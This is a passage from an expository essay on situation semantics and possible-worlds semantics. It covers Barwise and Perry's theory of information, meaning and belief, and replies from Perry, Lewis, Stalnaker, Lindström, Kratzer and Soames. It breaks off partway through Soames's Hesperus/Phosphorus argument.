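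Bertrand Russell's much older theory of descriptions also stops the argument. Russell took a sentence containing a phrase such as "the author of *Waverley*" to mean that exactly one thing fits the description and that this thing has some further property, so the phrase is not a name. Line 2 then means that exactly one x satisfies "(x = 1 and *p*) or (x = 0 and not *p*)", and that this x is 1. This version has no term δ*p* to replace with δ*q*, so line 3 does not follow. Russell also took a sentence to stand for a complex built from the things and properties it mentions, so lines 1 and 2 would stand for different complexes anyway.

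Possible-worlds theorists can accept the slingshot argument. They treat a sentence's truth value as its extension and add an intension, the set of worlds where the sentence is true. Lindström shows that if a description can pick out different objects in different worlds, the argument proves only that sentences true in the same worlds stand for the same thing. Barwise and Perry thought even this grouping of sentences was too coarse, because sentences true in the same worlds can be about different things.

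Perry (1996) gives the reasoning in *Evading the Slingshot*. "Peter picked a peck of pickled peppers" is about Peter, and so is its denial. Joining them with "or" gives another sentence about Peter, and "Mary is sitting, and Peter either picked a peck or didn't" is about him too. But that sentence is true in the same worlds as "Mary is sitting". If the set of worlds where a sentence is true determines what it is about, then "Mary is sitting" is also about Peter and, by the same reasoning, about everyone else. One way to avoid this conclusion is to deny that "Peter picked them or he didn't" is about anything, as Ludwig Wittgenstein did when he held that such sentences have no content.

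Rejecting the equivalence of sentences true in the same worlds does not block every version of the slingshot argument. The philosopher Ken Olson objected that Gödel's version needs only a much milder claim, that "a is F" stands for the same thing as "a is the x such that x is F and x = a". The second sentence introduces no new subject matter. Perry grants this but questions Gödel's next step, which replaces the description with another that picks out a by a different property. If the property used in the description is part of what the sentence stands for, the replacement changes what the sentence stands for. If only the object described is part of it, a modified slingshot threatens, and Perry has to question the milder claim as well.

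### The shopper with the torn sack

Perry's route to situations began with *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979). In it he describes following a trail of spilled sugar round a supermarket counter, looking for the shopper responsible so he could point out the mess. The trail grew thicker with every lap. He then realised that the torn sack was in his own cart, and he stopped to fix it.

An indexical is a word such as "I", "here" or "now", whose reference depends on who uses it, where and when. Perry changed his behaviour because he came to believe something he would express as "I am making a mess". If a name or description replaces "I", the belief no longer explains the change. Had he come to believe that John Perry was making a mess, he would have stopped only if he also believed that he was John Perry. Perry therefore called the indexical essential.

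The philosopher David Lewis sharpened the difficulty for possible worlds in the same year, in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*. Two gods live in one world and know every truth about it. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. Each god's information range already contains only one world, so he cannot learn which god he is by ruling out more worlds.

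Lewis's solution was to add a marked position to each world. The result, a centred world, consists of a world, a time and an individual. For the god on the tallest mountain, the range contains two centred worlds that share the same world, one centred on him and one on the other god. Learning who he is removes the second. The accessibility relation needs little change. It leads from (w, t, a) to (w′, t′, a′) if a, at time t in world w, cannot rule out being a′ at time t′ in w′.

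Centres also help to explain action. Schwarz (2015), in the blog post *Stalnaker on self-location II*, describes two people who want to meet and who both know that the first must turn left and the second right. They agree about the world and want the same thing, but turn different ways. On Lewis's account their beliefs differ, because they locate themselves at different places in the world.

The American philosopher Robert Stalnaker objects that centred contents make communication hard to describe. If Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac in another of Perry's examples, says "I am sad", his listener does not come to believe "I am sad". Stalnaker keeps the content of beliefs and assertions uncentred, so that speaker and listener can share it. When Lingens wrongly thinks he is Gustav Lauben, the content of his utterance is the set of worlds where whoever produced it is sad. On this account, someone who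 does not know who he is does not know where a particular utterance or thought occurs. The gods therefore do have two worlds to tell apart, because a god can wonder whether *this very thought* is occurring on the tallest mountain or the coldest.

Stalnaker still uses centres to connect a believer with the worlds that fit his beliefs, but does not count them as extra information. It follows that supposing the world to be a certain way leaves an agent no further question about who she is in it. Schwarz finds this implausible. If two agents begin with no information and gradually learn everything, then on Stalnaker's view the first must have been certain from the start that, if the world was as it turned out to be, she was not the second. Schwarz also argues that Lewis's framework can describe communication well enough.

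Partial situations do not solve this problem by themselves. A list containing "trailing sugar, John Perry; yes" would help a shopper who has forgotten his name no more than a complete world would. Barwise and Perry instead rely on the difference between a belief's content and the believer's state of mind, which also explained how Jon and John differed when the bear came towards Jon. The shopper's case therefore counts against treating beliefs as plain sets of worlds, but it gives no particular reason to replace worlds with partial situations.

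### Too much to compute

Barwise also objected to the size of the meanings that result from Montague's use of worlds. In Montague's system, the meaning of "talk" has to specify, for every possible world and every possible individual, whether that individual talks there. An adverb such as "rapidly" takes any such meaning and returns another. In *Some Computational Aspects of Situation Semantics* (1981), Barwise calculates the sizes for just ten individuals and five worlds. The meaning of "talk" then has fifty yes-or-no entries, so there are 2⁵⁰ possible meanings, about a thousand trillion. An adverb's meaning has to give an output for each of these, so there are (2⁵⁰) to the power 2⁵⁰ possible adverb meanings. Writing out a single one would take about seven petabytes, or seven million gigabytes, whereas with only one world it would take little more than a kilobyte.

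Barwise took his remedy from the theory of computation, where Stephen Kleene had introduced partial functions in 1938. Barwise required computations on them to be persistent, so that a result reached from partial information still holds when more information is added. He tried for some time to rebuild Montague's logic with partial functions, and concluded that possible worlds conflicted with the limits that partial information imposes.

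The calculation shows that nobody could store such meanings as tables. But a short rule can define a function on infinitely many inputs, as the rule for addition does. Barwise denied that the meaning of a word is a program in the speaker's head, so the size of a meaning does not determine how hard the word is to understand. The models of knowledge that descend from Hintikka's also do not need Montague's functions of functions. In such a model, a computer needs to look at only two worlds to check whether Ann knows that the hall lamp is lit.

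Worlds multiply quickly even there, because each independent yes-or-no question doubles their number. A house with thirty lamps has over a billion possible states. If Ann sees one lit lamp, her information range contains more than five hundred million worlds, while the scene in front of her contains one item.

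## The theory of Situations and Attitudes, 1983

The list "lit, hall lamp; yes" is short enough for anyone to store, but it does not explain how Ann could learn about the cellar from the hall, how she could learn anything from Ben's shout, or how she could believe something false. In their 1983 book, Barwise and Perry try to explain all three with a few basic parts. They build situations out of things, relations and places, and treat information, meaning and belief as relations between situations.

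### Abstract situations

Barwise and Perry start from real situations and treat individuals, properties, relations and places as what stays the same across them, as when Molly barks in the yard on two different mornings. Which of these constants an animal notices depends on its needs and senses, so a sea tortoise or a praying mantis may divide the same world in ways that people never notice. Barwise and Perry adopt the divisions they find in human language.

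From these parts they construct abstract situations. Lindström, in his *Critical Study*, describes an abstract situation as a set of basic states, each of the form

⟨l, ⟨r, x₁, …, xₙ⟩, i⟩

Here l is a region of space and time, r is a relation or property, and x₁ to xₙ are the things that stand in the relation or fail to. The last entry, i, is the polarity, 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Let l be the region that the house occupies during the minute when Ann looks at her lamp. The scene in the hall contains the basic state ⟨l, ⟨lit, hall lamp⟩, 1⟩, so it supports *p*. It contains no basic state of either polarity about the cellar lamp, so it leaves *q* open.

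Because each basic state has its own region, one abstract situation can describe a series of events. In an example from the book, Molly barks in one region, Mr. Levine shouts at her in another, and she is quiet in a third. If the regions are close together, the shouting worked. But the definition does not require the regions to be close or the events to be connected. It also allows an abstract situation in which Bertrand Russell sits down in 1920, one of the two authors sits at a desk sixty years later, and nothing else happens.

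Lindström compares abstract situations with the "state descriptions" that Carnap used before possible-worlds models existed. For a fixed stock of regions, relations and things, a state description contains exactly one answer, "yes" or "no", to every question. An abstract situation may contain neither answer or both. Barwise and Perry call an abstract situation incoherent if it contains both answers to a question, if it treats two different things as the same, or if it treats one thing as different from itself.

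Barwise and Perry use incoherent situations, none of which are factual, to distinguish between contradictions. Neither "Dad is fat and he is not fat" nor "Dad is stupid and he is not stupid" is true in any possible world, so a theory that identifies contents with sets of worlds gives them the same content. In situation semantics they describe different incoherent situations, one about Dad's weight and the other about his intelligence.

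### Types and constraints

Stating a regularity requires describing what many situations have in common. Barwise and Perry do this by replacing regions, relations or things in a basic state with placeholders. The pattern "tired, x; yes", "hungry, x; yes" and "philosopher, x; yes", with the same x throughout, fits every situation that contains a tired, hungry philosopher. Barwise and Perry call these patterns event-types, and Lindström calls them situation types. Assigning real things to the placeholders is called anchoring. A situation is of a given type if some anchoring of the type produces a part of that situation.

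A constraint is a basic state in which the relation is "involves" and the things related are types. For example, kissing involves touching, because any actual situation in which Mary kisses Bill is part of an actual situation in which Mary touches Bill. This constraint is necessary, since it follows from what kissing is. Smoke involves fire by a law of nature. A school bell's ringing involves the end of class only by convention, and a principal who decides that class should go on can break the connection.

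Not every regularity is a constraint. Suppose no wire connects the lamps but, by chance, the cellar lamp has been lit whenever the hall lamp was. On Barwise and Perry's view, accidental patterns carry no information, so the hall lamp would not indicate anything about the cellar. They consider the opposite view, which they name after the Scottish philosopher David Hume, that every regularity without exceptions is a constraint, but reject it because the world would then contain far too much meaning.

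The distinction between laws and accidents therefore matters a great deal, but Lindström complains that Barwise and Perry say little about it in the book. They leave "involves" as an undefined relation and require only that events conform to it. A possible-worlds theorist can define a law of wiring as a regularity that holds in every world with the same wiring, and a coincidence as one that holds in only some of those worlds. But this definition also takes something for granted, because it depends on first choosing worlds that agree in their wiring.

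### What the hall carries and what Ann can use

The electrician's wiring, which prevents the hall lamp from being lit while the cellar lamp is dark, is a constraint between two types:

- E: at region x: lit, hall lamp; yes
- E′: at region x: lit, cellar lamp; yes

Relative to the constraint that E involves E′, the scene in the hall rules out, or "precludes", any abstract situation that is incoherent or in which the cellar lamp or the hall lamp is dark in the region l. Barwise and Perry call the remaining situations that contain "lit, cellar lamp; yes" for l the scene's options. A list of events at the market, with nothing about the lamps, is neither precluded nor an option. The set of options is the information that the hall carries relative to this constraint, and if the constraint is factual, at least one of the options is factual too.

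Situation semantics, like possible-worlds semantics, represents information by a set of alternatives. The possible-worlds theorist ends up with a single world, in which the wiring links the lamps and both are lit, while the set in situation semantics has many members. The smallest settles only the state of the cellar lamp, and others settle the state of every lamp in the street.

All of this is true whether or not Ann knows anything about the wiring. To use the information, she must be attuned to the constraint, and Barwise and Perry explain attunement in terms of what an agent can do. An animal is attuned to the connection between smoke and fire if it can detect smoke and, when it does, responds in a way that suits fire. It does not need language or a theory of combustion. Varol Akman's *Situational Semantics* gives the example of a milkman who comes at about eight every morning. A customer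 who relies on this is attuned to a regularity, even though it fails on holidays.

If Ann goes down to turn off the cellar lamp whenever she sees the hall lamp lit, she is attuned to the wiring, even if she has never thought about wires. A visitor who sees the same scene, which carries the same information, learns nothing about the cellar. So in this theory a person can have access to information without having its consequences. The same idea might apply to Elwood, who knows that 7 + 5 = 12 but not the rest of mathematics. Barwise and Perry suggest that mathematics studies a class of necessary constraints, and someone can be attuned to one constraint and not to another. They admit they had not thought this suggestion through.

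Most constraints hold only under certain conditions. Birds evolved where they had a clear path to anything they could see, and they fly into glass doors because this is no longer always true. A bird that lives where there is no glass does not need to be sensitive to this condition. Formally, Barwise and Perry add the condition to the first type in the constraint. The wiring constraint is factual only if E also includes an item such as "working, cellar bulb; yes". When the bulb burns out, the unconditional version to which Ann is attuned misinforms her, and she believes that the cellar lamp is lit when it is dark.

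Conditions also complicate chains of information. An X-ray shows a vet that the dog Jackie has a broken leg, and the vet tells her owner Jonny, who has not seen the X-ray. The American philosopher Fred Dretske held that information always passes along such a chain. He called this the "Xerox principle", since a copy of a copy still shows what was on the original. In Barwise and Perry's terms, this makes "involves" transitive, so if one type involves a second, and the second involves a third, the first involves the third. When the constraints are conditional, the combined constraint may apply to no situation. For example, if one constraint holds only until midnight on December 31, 1999, and another only after that, no situation meets both conditions.

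### Meaning as a relation between situations

Barwise and Perry explain the meaning of sentences in the same way as the meaning of smoke. The meaning of an indicative sentence is a conventional constraint that links situations in which someone utters it with the situations that the utterance describes. They give the rule for "I am sitting". An utterance u and a situation e stand in the relation if and only if there are a region l and a person a such that

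- in u, a speaks at l
- in e, a sits at l.

An utterance's interpretation consists of the situations that the sentence's meaning relates to it. If Ben shouts "My lamp is lit" from the cellar, the interpretation consists of situations in which the cellar lamp is lit. If Ann shouts the same words, it consists of situations in which the hall lamp is lit. The two utterances have the same meaning, because the meaning is the whole relation between utterances and situations. Barwise and Perry call this reuse of a sentence to make different claims the efficiency of language. They think logicians overlooked it because they treated the sentences of mathematics, which make the same claim whoever utters them, as the standard case.

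The interpretation of an utterance depends on the speaker's connections with the world, as well as on the speaker, time and place. In Perry's example, the meaning of "I am sitting next to David" links situations in which someone utters the sentence and uses "David" to refer to a certain person with situations in which the speaker sits next to that person. Many people are called David, and the name's meaning does not determine which one the speaker has in mind. A speaker can also rely on a further situation to identify something. There are millions of dogs in the world, but a woman who says "the dog needs to go out" relies on the fact that her household has only one.

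Since meaning is a relation, a hearer who knows one side of it can learn about the other. In an example from the book, a man in disguise at a costume party says to his host, "My wife will be late." The host knows who he is and learns something about a particular woman. A stranger who overhears learns that the man in the costume is married. Later the man says "That's my wife" to a friend who recognises the woman but had not recognised him. The friend learns who is in the costume, although the costume is not part of the situation the man's words describe.

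In the possible-worlds model of Ben's shout, the theorist deletes the worlds where Ben's lamp is dark, which assumes that Ann understands him without explaining how. Situation semantics explains her understanding as attunement to a constraint. A guest who knows no English is not attuned to that constraint, and might learn from the shout only that someone is in the cellar.

### Two kinds of "not"

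A sentence divides the abstract situations into those in which it is true, those in which it is false, and those that leave it open. (An incoherent situation can belong to both of the first two groups.) "Not" can therefore mean different things. Strong negation, ¬*A*, is true where *A* is false and false where *A* is true. Weak negation, −*A*, is true wherever *A* is not true and false where *A* is true. In a possible world they come to the same thing. In the hall they do not:

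| Situation | *q* | Strong negation, ¬*q* | Weak negation, −*q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hall alone | open | open | true |
| The cellar, with its lamp lit | true | false | false |
| The cellar, with its lamp dark | false | true | true |

Strong negation preserves persistence. A situation that makes ¬*q* true contains the item "lit, cellar lamp; no", and so does every larger situation. Weak negation does not preserve persistence, since −*q* is true in the hall but no longer true in a larger situation that includes a lit cellar lamp. Weak negation in effect provides a sentence meaning "nothing here settles that *q* is true", which could not be expressed in Kripke's models of growing information.

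Whether all sentences are persistent affects how truth can be defined. If they are, a theorist can call a statement true when some actual situation makes it true. Then *A* and ¬*A* are never both true. If one actual situation made *A* true and another made ¬*A* true, Barwise and Perry's assumptions would guarantee an actual situation containing both situations. By persistence, this larger situation would make both sentences true and so be incoherent, but no actual situation is incoherent.

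This definition fails once the language includes weak negation. The hall makes −*q* true, the lit cellar makes *q* true, and both situations are actual, so *q* and its weak negation would both be true. Descriptions with "the" cause a similar problem. "The dog is asleep" may fit a small situation that contains exactly one dog, asleep, but not a larger one that contains several dogs.

For sentences like "The cat is on the mat", Barwise and Perry follow the English philosopher J. L. Austin, who held that a speaker always refers to a particular actual situation. The statement is true if that situation contains exactly one cat and exactly one mat, and the cat is on the mat. It is false if the situation contains exactly one of each and the cat is not on the mat. If the situation does not contain exactly one of each, the statement has no truth value, even if there are cats and mats elsewhere.

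### What someone believes and the state of mind they are in

When a bear comes towards Jon, Jon and John can believe the same thing about it, but only Jon is disposed to say that it is coming "towards me". People in the same state of mind can also believe different things. In Lindström's example, two people each accept the sentence "I am Napoleon", but each believes it about himself. A state of mind has a true or false content only in combination with the circumstances of the person in it.

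Barwise and Perry represent a state of mind by a situation type with special placeholders, including i for the agent and t for whatever the agent is attending to. They work out a case in which Alice hits Tom and both of them see it. The method applies to the bear as follows, with b for the bear:

| | State of mind | Who the placeholder stands for | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jon | coming towards, b, i; yes | i is Jon | coming towards, b, Jon; yes |
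| John | coming towards, b, t; yes | t is Jon | coming towards, b, Jon; yes |

The content explains why both men are right or both wrong, while the state of mind explains why Jon runs and John shouts a warning. Likewise, Perry stopped to fix the torn sack when he entered a state of mind containing the placeholder i. Lewis had put the marked individual into the content of a belief. Barwise and Perry put it into the state of mind instead, so two people can still share the content, as Stalnaker also wanted.

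Separating the state from the content also explains how a sensible person can believe something impossible. Jim sees his brother's dog Molly sleeping, doesn't recognise her, and says, "She is sleeping but Molly isn't sleeping." His state of mind has two placeholders, x and y, with "sleeping, x; yes" and "sleeping, y; no", which is coherent. But x and y are both anchored to Molly, so the content contains both "yes" and "no" for the same dog. He could not find the mistake by reflecting on his thoughts, because it lies in their connection to the dog.

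### Belief as a relation to situations

The book contains two theories of belief. Chapter 9 treats belief as a relation between a person and abstract situations, without using states of mind, because Barwise and Perry wanted to find out where this simpler theory would fail. The theory in Chapter 10 uses states of mind.

Barwise and Perry begin with an example of seeing that something is so. John cooks an egg, leaves it at Sarah's place and goes back to the kitchen. Sarah goes to wash and returns to find a dirty plate, with Joe and Jim beside it, looking innocent. The dog is outside and John is still in the kitchen, so Sarah sees that Joe or Jim ate her egg, but not which of them did. In every situation that fits what she sees and knows, one of the two ate it, but it is Joe in some and Jim in others.

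For belief, Lindström reconstructs the theory as follows. Let s be a situation that includes a person i. What i believes in s sorts abstract situations into those definitely in accord with the beliefs, those that the beliefs definitely exclude, and those that are neither. With Bᵢ*A* for "i believes that *A*", the clauses are:

- Bᵢ*A* is true in s if and only if *A* is true in every situation that i's beliefs in s do not exclude.
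- Bᵢ*A* is false in s if and only if *A* fails to be true in at least one situation definitely in accord with i's beliefs in s.

The clauses leave room for a middle case because s itself is partial, and may not settle what i believes. Suppose that s includes Ann looking at the hall lamp, and settles that she believes it is lit but not whether she believes that one switch controls both lamps:

| Abstract situations | Relation to Ann's beliefs in s |
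|---|---|
| contain "yes" for both lamps | in accord |
| contain "yes" for the hall lamp but not for the cellar lamp | neither |
| do not contain "yes" for the hall lamp | excluded |

"Ann believes *p*" is true in s, because every situation that her beliefs do not exclude makes *p* true. "Ann believes *q*" is not true, because some situations in the middle row do not make *q* true. It is not false either, because every situation in the top row makes *q* true. We can enlarge s to include her answer when Ben asks about the cellar. If she says it must be lit too, her beliefs exclude the middle row, and "Ann believes *q*" becomes true. If she says she has no idea, some situations in the middle row are in accord with her beliefs, and the sentence becomes false.

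"Exclude" has an unusual sense here. A scene in the next street, with no hall lamp, is compatible with everything Ann believes, but it does not make *p* true. The theory must therefore count it as excluded, or it would imply that she does not believe *p*. The situations that remain are those that make everything she believes true, however much else they leave open.

It follows that belief distributes over "and", so Ann believes "*A* and *B*" if and only if she believes *A* and believes *B*. This is because a situation makes "*A* and *B*" true when it makes both *A* and *B* true. "Ann believes *A* and *B*" is false exactly when some situation in accord with her beliefs fails to make *A* true or fails to make *B* true. Lindström calls these principles somewhat controversial, and they do not follow from the use of partial situations alone. He describes a more minimal theory that relates people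 directly to propositions, where a proposition pairs the set of situations that make a sentence true with the set that make it false. In that theory, someone could believe "*A* and *B*" without believing *A*.

Ann need not believe every logical truth, as she must in the possible-worlds model. The one-item situation "lit, hall lamp; yes" does not make "*q* or ¬*q*" true. Once she has said that she has no idea about the cellar, that situation may be in accord with her beliefs, and then it is false that she believes "*q* or ¬*q*". This is a harsh conclusion about someone who would surely agree with the sentence if Ben put it to her.

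In a possible-worlds model, someone who believes "*q* and ¬*q*" has no accessible worlds, and so counts as believing everything. The theory in Chapter 9 of *Situations and Attitudes* does not have this result. The situations that remain for such a person are incoherent and contain both "yes" and "no" for the cellar lamp. One of them contains nothing else, so it does not make it true that a bear is coming, and the person does not thereby believe that one is.

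The theory still has some unwanted consequences. If every situation that makes *A* true also makes *B* true, anyone who believes *A* believes *B*. A situation makes an "or" sentence true if it makes one half true, so anyone who believes that Jim ate an anchovy also believes that Jim ate an anchovy or Fred Lynn plays center field. Barwise and Perry had objected to the worlds approach because it implied that people had beliefs about a baseball player they had never heard of, and on Lindström's reconstruction their own theory has the same implication in this case. Lindström also shows that adding weak negation to the language brings back logical omniscience.

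The theory also had a technical difficulty. If Ann has only true beliefs about a situation that includes her, the situation may accord with her own beliefs. The basic state that records this contains the whole situation, so the situation would be a part of itself. The book's set theory forbids this, and later versions of situation semantics adopted a set theory that allows it.

Barwise and Perry were most dissatisfied with how Chapter 9 treats names. Hesperus, the evening star, and Phosphorus, the morning star, are both the planet Venus. In Chapter 9 the names contribute only the planet, so if the Greek philosopher Thales believes that Hesperus is visible in the evening, he also believes that Phosphorus is. Barwise and Perry accept the report about Phosphorus as true but misleading, since it would give a hearer the wrong idea of what Thales would say or do. To explain why it misleads, they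 need the states of mind of Chapter 10, where a person can have two ideas anchored to one planet. There, a person believes *A* when he is in a state of mind that, given what its parts are anchored to, describes only situations in which *A* is true.

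## Replies from defenders of possible worlds, 1981 to 1994

Defenders of possible worlds began to respond before the 1983 book appeared. On December 30, 1981, at a symposium of the American Philosophical Association, Jaakko and Merrill Hintikka commented on an article by Barwise and Perry with the same title as the book. In the printed version, *Situations, Possible Worlds, and Attitudes* (Hintikka and Hintikka 1989), they compare philosophers to a cannibal tribe whose chieftains must eat a predecessor to gain office. They complain that philosophers with a new theory would rather destroy the old one than find out whether the two fit together.

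In July 1985 Stalnaker and Perry each gave a paper at a Stanford symposium on possible worlds. They wrote independently and were not replying to each other, but both found common ground between the two theories.

### How complete a world has to be

Lewis held that other worlds are as concrete as this one. Stalnaker answered in his 1976 paper *Possible Worlds* that a way things might be is a property the universe could have, not another universe.

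Perry (1986) argued in *From Worlds to Situations* that theorists who hold a certain conception of worlds can reasonably extend their theory into a version of situation theory. Stalnaker's conception might be extended this way. If a complete way for the universe to be is a property, so is the hall's having a lit lamp. The lamp property settles only one question instead of all of them, but a theorist who accepts complete ways for things to be has no obvious reason to reject incomplete ones. On Lewis's conception, the incomplete things would be parts of universes, and the linguist Angelika Kratzer later used parts of worlds as situations.

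In *Possible worlds and situations* (1986), Stalnaker pointed out that some possible-worlds theorists do not treat worlds as basic either. Alvin Plantinga and Robert Adams define worlds in terms of states of affairs or propositions. Max Cresswell constructs them from simpler elements, much as Barwise and Perry construct abstract situations.

The teaching notes *Sider/Bennett Modality Seminar Spring 2014* (2014) summarise Stalnaker's own account, which also uses propositions. A set of propositions is maximally consistent if it is consistent and contains every proposition consistent with it. Stalnaker does not define consistency. Each maximally consistent set is a world, and together the worlds divide up the possibilities as finely as the propositions allow. If the only propositions are about the two lamps, there are four worlds. Adding propositions about whether the cellar walls are white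 makes eight. Like the worlds Hintikka described in 1969, these worlds need not settle anything the propositions are not about. They still differ from situations, because the scene in the hall does not settle the state of the cellar lamp even though there is a proposition about it.

Lindström explains that the size of worlds that settle everything gives Barwise and Perry a further reason to reject them. The things in Barwise and Perry's theory include sets, so a complete description of everything needs an entry for every set. Set theory has no set of all sets, and a description with an entry for every set is also too large to be a set, so their theory does not count it as a thing. This is a problem for a theorist who constructs worlds as sets and also wants them to settle questions about every set. It does not affect Lewis, who did not think that worlds were descriptions, or the model of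 two lamps, in which a complete description has two entries.

### From situations to worlds

Lindström compares situations and worlds to periods and instants of time. We can define a period as the set of instants within it, or define an instant by the ever shorter periods that converge on it. Similarly, a theorist can define situations in terms of worlds or worlds in terms of situations.

To define situations in terms of worlds, the theorist represents each situation by the set of worlds that contain it. If the lamps are independent, so that all four worlds are possible, some of the results are:

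| Situation | Worlds that contain it |
|---|---|
| no items | w1, w2, w3, w4 |
| hall lamp lit | w1, w2 |
| cellar lamp dark | w2, w4 |
| hall lamp lit, cellar lamp dark | w2 |
| hall lamp both lit and not lit | none |

A coherent situation can contain "yes", "no" or nothing about each of the two lamps, so there are nine coherent situations. Translating them into sets of worlds loses nothing so far, because each situation corresponds to a different set and adding an item to a situation shrinks its set.

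Sets of worlds can also represent information that no single situation in this example can. When the caretaker shouts that at least one lamp is lit, this leaves the set {w1, w2, w3}. No list of items corresponds to this set, because a list can specify whether a particular lamp is lit or leave that open, but cannot represent the information that at least one of them is lit. A situation theorist has to use several alternative situations, as Barwise and Perry did for Sarah, who saw that Joe or Jim had eaten her egg.

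The translation works less well if some combinations are impossible. Suppose the wiring rules out w2. Then w1, where both lamps are lit, is the only world with a lit hall lamp, so the scene in the hall and the larger scene with both lit lamps correspond to the same set of worlds. The theorist can separate them by adding worlds with different wiring, but not if the connection is necessary. For example, Mary touches Bill in every world where she kisses him, so a situation that contains only the kiss and one that contains both the kiss and the touch are parts of the same worlds.

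Mathematics is the extreme case, since possible-worlds semantics allows only two mathematical propositions, one true in every world and one true in none. Perry cites a 1985 paper by Barwise on the problems this causes for mathematical conditionals. Incoherent situations also become indistinguishable. All seven in the lamp example correspond to the empty set, and the translation likewise erases the difference between the situation in which Dad is fat and not fat and the one in which he is stupid and not stupid.

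The translation also raises a problem about subject matter. The sentences "*p*" and "*p*, and *q* or not *q*" are both true in w1 and w2 and no other world. The scene in the hall supports the first but not the second, because it settles nothing about the cellar lamp. If the content of a sentence is a set of worlds, both sentences have the content {w1, w2}, and the theory does not capture the fact that the second is partly about the cellar.

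A possible-worlds theorist can recover the difference by giving each sentence a family of sets. Three coherent situations support "*p*": one contains only the lit hall lamp, and the other two also settle whether the cellar lamp is lit. They correspond to the sets {w1, w2}, {w1} and {w2}. Only the last two situations support the longer sentence, so its family contains only {w1} and {w2}. The two sentences now differ in content, although all the worlds are complete. Each family lists the situations that support its sentence, with each situation represented by a set of worlds. A theorist who uses such families has therefore extended possible-worlds theory into a version of situation theory, as Perry recommended, and disagrees with Barwise and Perry mainly about whether worlds or situations are basic.

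### From worlds to situations

In the opposite reduction, the theorist represents a world by a family of situations that converge on it. The family for w1 has four members, which are the situation with no items, one with only the hall lamp lit, one with only the cellar lamp lit, and one with both lit. Any two members are parts of some member, and every question has an answer in at least one member.

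With two lamps, the largest member of the family is w1 itself, so the reduction achieves little. With infinitely many questions, there may be no largest member. For example, a series of situations could run from the hall to the house, the street and the town, each containing the one before. Every question would be settled at some point in the series, though no single situation would settle them all. Lindström suggests that, from the standpoint of situation theory, complete worlds are best seen as ideal limits of such series, and that this reduction is the more fundamental one.

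This view does not require any one thing that settles every question, but the problem of size remains. Suppose a family of situations converges on a complete description of everything. The family cannot be a set, because combining the items in all the members of a set of situations produces another set, and here the result would be the complete description, which is too large to be a set.

### The murderer of whom?

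Barwise and Perry had used phrases such as "the dog", which have to fit exactly one thing in some limited situation, as evidence for partial situations. The American philosopher Scott Soames argued in 1986 that such phrases do not support situation semantics.

Lindström reconstructs the argument as follows. Someone finds Smith's body and says "The murderer is insane", without knowing who the murderer is. Barwise and Perry's theory allows two readings of "the murderer". On the referential reading, the phrase picks out a person in some background situation, and the rest of the sentence is about that person. The speaker cannot mean this, because she has nobody in particular in mind. On the attributive reading, the sentence is true in any situation that contains exactly one murderer, who is insane. This includes a situation in which an insane murderer kills Brown and Smith dies in an accident.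 But what the speaker said is not true there, because she was talking about Smith's murderer.

Soames concluded that "murderer" here has an unspoken place for a victim, and that the context fills it with Smith. The sentence then means "The murderer of Smith, whoever he is, is insane", and a complete world can make it true or false. It is true in a world if exactly one person there murdered Smith and that person is insane. Since the context has to supply the victim anyway, partial situations add nothing to the analysis.

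A situation theorist could answer that the speaker refers to the scene with Smith's body, so Brown's murderer is irrelevant to whether her statement is true. This makes her statement true or false in the right cases. But Barwise and Perry also use a sentence's interpretation to describe what people believe, and on the attributive reading the interpretation does not involve Smith.

Lindström gives the counterexample of a police officer who hears over the phone that someone has committed a brutal murder, and says "The murderer is insane". The officer does not know the victim or the place, so Lindström thinks the context supplies nothing to complete the description. But an actual situation with exactly one murderer is causally connected to the officer's statement, and the statement is true if that murderer is insane.

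Soames could fill in "the person whose death I have just heard about", but the statement would then be about the officer and the phone call. A colleague who heard about the murder on the radio could agree with the officer without having received a call. Soames could better reply that the chain of causes connecting the officer to the situation also connects him to the victim. If the officer can talk about a situation he has never seen because of this chain, it is hard to see why he cannot also talk about the person killed in it. The example therefore gives only weak support to partial situations.

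Other sentences need more than one limited situation. Soames (2005), in *Why Incomplete Definite Descriptions do not Defeat Russell's Theory of Descriptions*, considers "I parked the car just behind some cars across the street". No single situation can contain exactly one car and also the cars across the street. By then Soames thought that such a sentence literally means what Russell's theory says it means, which is false because it implies that there is only one car. On this view, the speaker asserts something richer, such as that he parked the car belonging to him behind the others.

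The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an example from Soames's 1986 paper, set in a sleep laboratory: "Everyone is asleep and is being monitored by a research assistant." If "everyone" covers all the people in the situation under discussion, the research assistants must be asleep too. The linguist Robin Cooper later avoided this result by letting different phrases in a sentence draw on different situations, so that "everyone" can cover only the patients. Barwise and Perry had already used a background situation for some descriptions, and Soames recognised that a situation theorist might extend the idea.

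Kratzer, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, answers the objection about attributive readings with an example. Two people in Glacier National Park see a bear cross the road at night, and one says, "The bear might be a grizzly." The sighting contains one bear, Bruno, who is in fact a black bear. The speaker means that, for all they can tell, whatever bear is there is a grizzly, not that Bruno in particular might be one. But if the sighting limits "the bear" to the bears in it, the phrase seems able to pick out only Bruno.

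In Kratzer's solution, the word "might" leads from the actual sighting to the possible situations that the available evidence cannot distinguish from it. Each of these is also limited and contains one bear, which "the bear" picks out. In some of them the bear is a grizzly, so the sentence is true. Similarly, if the person who finds Smith's body says "The murderer *must* be insane", the sentence covers only situations that fit her evidence. If she has seen that someone stabbed Smith, these exclude the one in which he dies in an accident.

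This reply works if situations are parts of possible worlds, and Soames had said in 1986 that his objection might not apply to such theories. The reply shows that partial situations can explain how "the bear" works. But a possible-worlds theorist can get the same result by filling in "that we are looking at", so the example does not show that partial situations are necessary. Kratzer also accepts that some unspoken restrictions have other sources. She cites a notice in a bathroom in York, England, that asked people not to dispose of "anything down the toilet, except toilet paper".

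### One planet with two names

In 1985, Soames had already gone beyond descriptions and objected to the whole idea that the content of a sentence is a set of circumstances. Barwise and Perry spent eight pages on his objection in *Shifting Situations and Shaken Attitudes*, published the same year.

Soames (2007), in *Why Propositions Can’t be Sets of Truth-Supporting Circumstances*, restates the objection. It applies whether the circumstances are complete worlds or the abstract situations of Barwise and Perry, and uses these assumptions:

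- The content of a sentence is the set of circumstances in which it is true.
- "The ancients believed that *A*" reports a relation between the ancients and the content of *A*.
- Anyone who believes "*A* and *B*" believes *A* and believes *B*.
- The content of a name is the thing it refers to.
- Replacing a name with another name that has the same content does not change the content of a simple sentence.

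The argument then goes as follows.

1. The ancients believed that "Hesperus" referred to Hesperus and "Phosphorus" referred to Phosphorus.
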